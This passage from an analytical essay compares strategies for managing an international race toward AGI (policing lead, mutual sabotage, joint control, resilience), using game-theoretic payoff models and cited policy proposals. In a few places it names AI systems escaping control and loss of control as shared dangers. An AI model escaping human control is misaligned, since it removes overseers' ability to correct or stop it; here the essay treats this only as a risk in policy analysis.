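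Buterin did not think this would be enough in every case. In January 2025 he described an emergency measure that would cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and each approval would cover every chip or none. Nobody could use the measure to shut down a rival and spare an ally, so it would be much less useful for domination. But countries that relied more on AI would still lose more from a pause, so a less dependent government might be tempted to call for one.

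RAND researchers have developed versions of this approach for the United States. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the country prepare to get through the transition to AGI without disaster, whatever course it takes, rather than try to win or slow the race. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter any new military capabilities adversaries get from AI.

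Mazarr proposes a similar plan called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and protect its society against accidents, terrorists and AI systems that escape control.

Governments may have a selfish reason to invest in resilience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries compete over the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 10 from AI but loses 6 to failures does worse than one that gains 7 and loses 1.

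The RAND versions are more threatening than Buterin's. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening the AI industry, which a country preparing to dominate others would also do. Weapons that counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces may also be useful for attacking them. Mazarr expects this to be tolerable because superintelligence will arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so no country will face a single moment of defeat. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes that forecast less certain, though factories and armies still take time to change.

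### Which game the race resembles

Joint control can last only if each government is willing to hold back when it expects the others to do the same, as in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does. Adding new "wonder weapons," repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike to the model makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

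Katzke and Futerman start from assumptions that advocates of racing share, but reach a more hopeful conclusion. They suppose that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this, act rationally and care most about survival. A race could end in war, loss of control or tyranny at home, so each government would most prefer that nobody race. This is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma.

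In their example, each country gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. The table's other two entries seem to be swapped, because they give more to the country left behind than to the one racing alone. With the entries corrected, racing alone is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0. By the formula for the Stag Hunt, restraint is then the better choice if the other country is more than 11 percent likely to restrain itself. The threshold is low because mutual restraint is worth five times as much as racing alone in the example.

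Other values give much less comfortable results.

| Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Restraint pays if the other is this likely to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | More than 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | More than 67% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −6 | More than 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never (Prisoner's Dilemma) |

In the second row, the threshold is (2 − 0) / [(2 − 0) + (4 − 3)], or 2/3. In the third, the payoff for being left behind is −6, so the same calculation gives 8/9. Both countries still prefer mutual restraint, but a government that is 80 percent confident its rival will hold back would now race.

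Inspections can supply some of the missing confidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is restraining itself, and inspectors then find nothing. If inspectors would have caught 60 percent of secret projects, the government's confidence rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 percent. That is enough in the second row but not in the third, where inspectors would have to catch about 88 percent. Katzke and Futerman say that inspections could support cooperation even if they were far from perfect, but this is true only if being left behind is not too terrible.

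Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that one model can produce both games. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and a fast one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The one that does gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting *A*, but a cautious country facing a fast one has only a chance *x* of getting it. If either goes fast, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for war, misuse and loss of control.

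Going fast alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a Stag Hunt, and a little algebra shows that caution pays when the chance that the other is cautious exceeds

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

For example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the gain is 16. If the harm is 10, both countries race. If the harm is 20, a government should be cautious if it thinks its rival is more than 80 percent likely to be cautious. If the harm is 80, that threshold falls to 20 percent.

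The two camps therefore disagree mainly about how large the shared danger is compared with the gain from racing alone. A decisive advantage would make being first more valuable, but, as Katzke and Futerman argue, it would also make war and loss of control more likely and more damaging.

If the warnings behind all four plans are right, the race is a Stag Hunt with a high threshold. But a government that thinks the danger is small will see a Prisoner's Dilemma and race even if it fully trusts its rival. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger to be equally serious. If only one takes it seriously, the other will race, and the worried one will have to race too. Inspectors can show that a rival is complying, but they can't make a government want to comply, so shared evidence about the danger is at least as important as inspection.

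Repeated play usually helps because governments can punish a cheat in the next round, but it helps less here because AGI could end the game first. Abraham and colleagues therefore also model a race in which AGI may arrive in any round and each country keeps to its first choice until then. In the example with a harm of 10, caution on both sides can last only if it earns each country more per round than racing alone would. The required difference grows as AGI seems closer, which makes agreement harder. It must be at least 0.7 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, 6 if the chance is 50 percent, and 24 if it is 80 percent.

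### The plans compared

The table rates how strongly each plan would contribute to a security dilemma. The ratings are based on the assumptions that every major AI power takes part in joint control and that resilience mostly means protecting people and software.

| Test | Policing lead | Mutual sabotage | Joint control | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conflict of aims** | High: the leader sets rules for everyone | Low: each side only has to deny the other dominance | Medium: members must agree on binding rules | Low: countries can protect different ways of life |
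| **Doubt about intentions** | High: the leader's promises must hold after it can safely break them | High: each side must guess when research becomes a bid for dominance | Medium: inspectors can check conduct but not future plans | Low: protecting people reveals little ambition to rule others |
| **Attack and defense** | High: policing requires the power to defeat others' defenses | High: AI sites must stay easy to attack | Medium: enforcement needs some power to attack | Low: attacks achieve less |
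| **Telling protection from domination** | High: a force that can police can also conquer | High: preparing for sabotage looks like preparing for war | Medium: shared command helps, but the force can still attack | Low for vaccines, higher for hidden data centers |
| **Power shifts** | High: rivals have a reason to strike before the lead is complete | High: a side nearly safe from sabotage becomes a target | Medium: members advance together, but a cheat could leap ahead | Medium: the race continues |
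| **Mutual vulnerability** | High: policing a nuclear power means overcoming its deterrent | Medium: nuclear deterrence remains, but sabotage could escalate | Low while members keep their deterrents | Low unless defenses protect one side's cities from retaliation |
| **Central authority** | High: outsiders never consented to the leader's rule | Medium: each side judges violations for itself | Medium: members could capture the authority, or it could collapse | Medium: nobody can enforce promises |

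The policing lead is the plan most prone to the dilemma. Its problems reinforce one another because, as the lead grows, rivals have less reason to trust the coalition's promises and less time to resist. Mutual sabotage comes next, because it requires rivals to stay ready to attack each other on uncertain evidence. Joint control is less dangerous once it is running, although countries may fear one another while they build it. Resilience is the least prone, and Buterin's version without the emergency switch is the least threatening of all.

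Resilience, the safest plan by this measure, still lets many dangerous projects continue. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a system that no defense could stop. If all five continue, as they would under resilience, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. A joint authority that allowed only one of them would reduce that chance to 2 percent.

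Under joint control, members give up other kinds of safety. A member that keeps its promises can fall behind one that cheats, and if the authority makes a bad decision, no independent laboratory can show it was wrong. Under mutual sabotage, each country gives up reliable protection for its own AI industry, and neither gains much protection against a small group with a pathogen. A policing coalition might be able to stop both kinds of danger, but it would have to hurry through the riskiest stage of AI development, and everyone else would lose any protection against the coalition.

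Governments could also follow different plans at the same time. If the United States dispersed and hardened its data centers on Mazarr's advice while China relied on MAIM, Chinese officials might think the United States was protecting itself from sabotage before a bid for dominance. The American precautions would then provoke the attacks they were meant to prevent. Vaccines, clean air and published software fixes carry little of this risk, so governments can add them to any of the four plans.

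### How the ranking depends on its assumptions

Resilience ranks best only if a sudden, decisive advantage is unlikely. If one country could gain such an advantage within months, its rivals would have to treat every well-protected AI program as a possible bid for dominance, and joint control would become the plan least prone to the security dilemma. Merely believing that such an advantage is possible could have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

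If a decisive advantage is impossible, and governments know it, the policing lead becomes less frightening because it cannot give its holder control over a nuclear power. Mutual sabotage might then be the most dangerous plan, since countries would risk war to prevent something that could not happen.

Joint control depends on finding hidden projects and on including the right countries. If developers could train the most dangerous systems on a few thousand hidden chips, members could not meet even the 67 percent threshold for long. Mutual sabotage would fail too, because nobody can sabotage a site they can't find. If China or the United States refused to join, an authority that enforced its rules on that country would face almost all the problems of the policing lead.

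The ranking also matters less if a major rival would seize what it wanted even when it was safe. Reassuring such a government achieves little, and resilience would leave it free to race. A lead or a credible threat of sabotage might protect others better, despite the risk of war. But a coalition could be confident enough to act on this judgment and still be wrong about its rival.

Defenses may also prove inadequate. If someone discovered a cheap weapon that masks, vaccines and secure software could not stop, resilience would still frighten nobody, but it would no longer keep people safe. Governments would then need to police the weapon quickly, and they would have to choose in an emergency between joint control and a policing lead. They could reduce that danger by negotiating the rules of joint control while defenses still worked.
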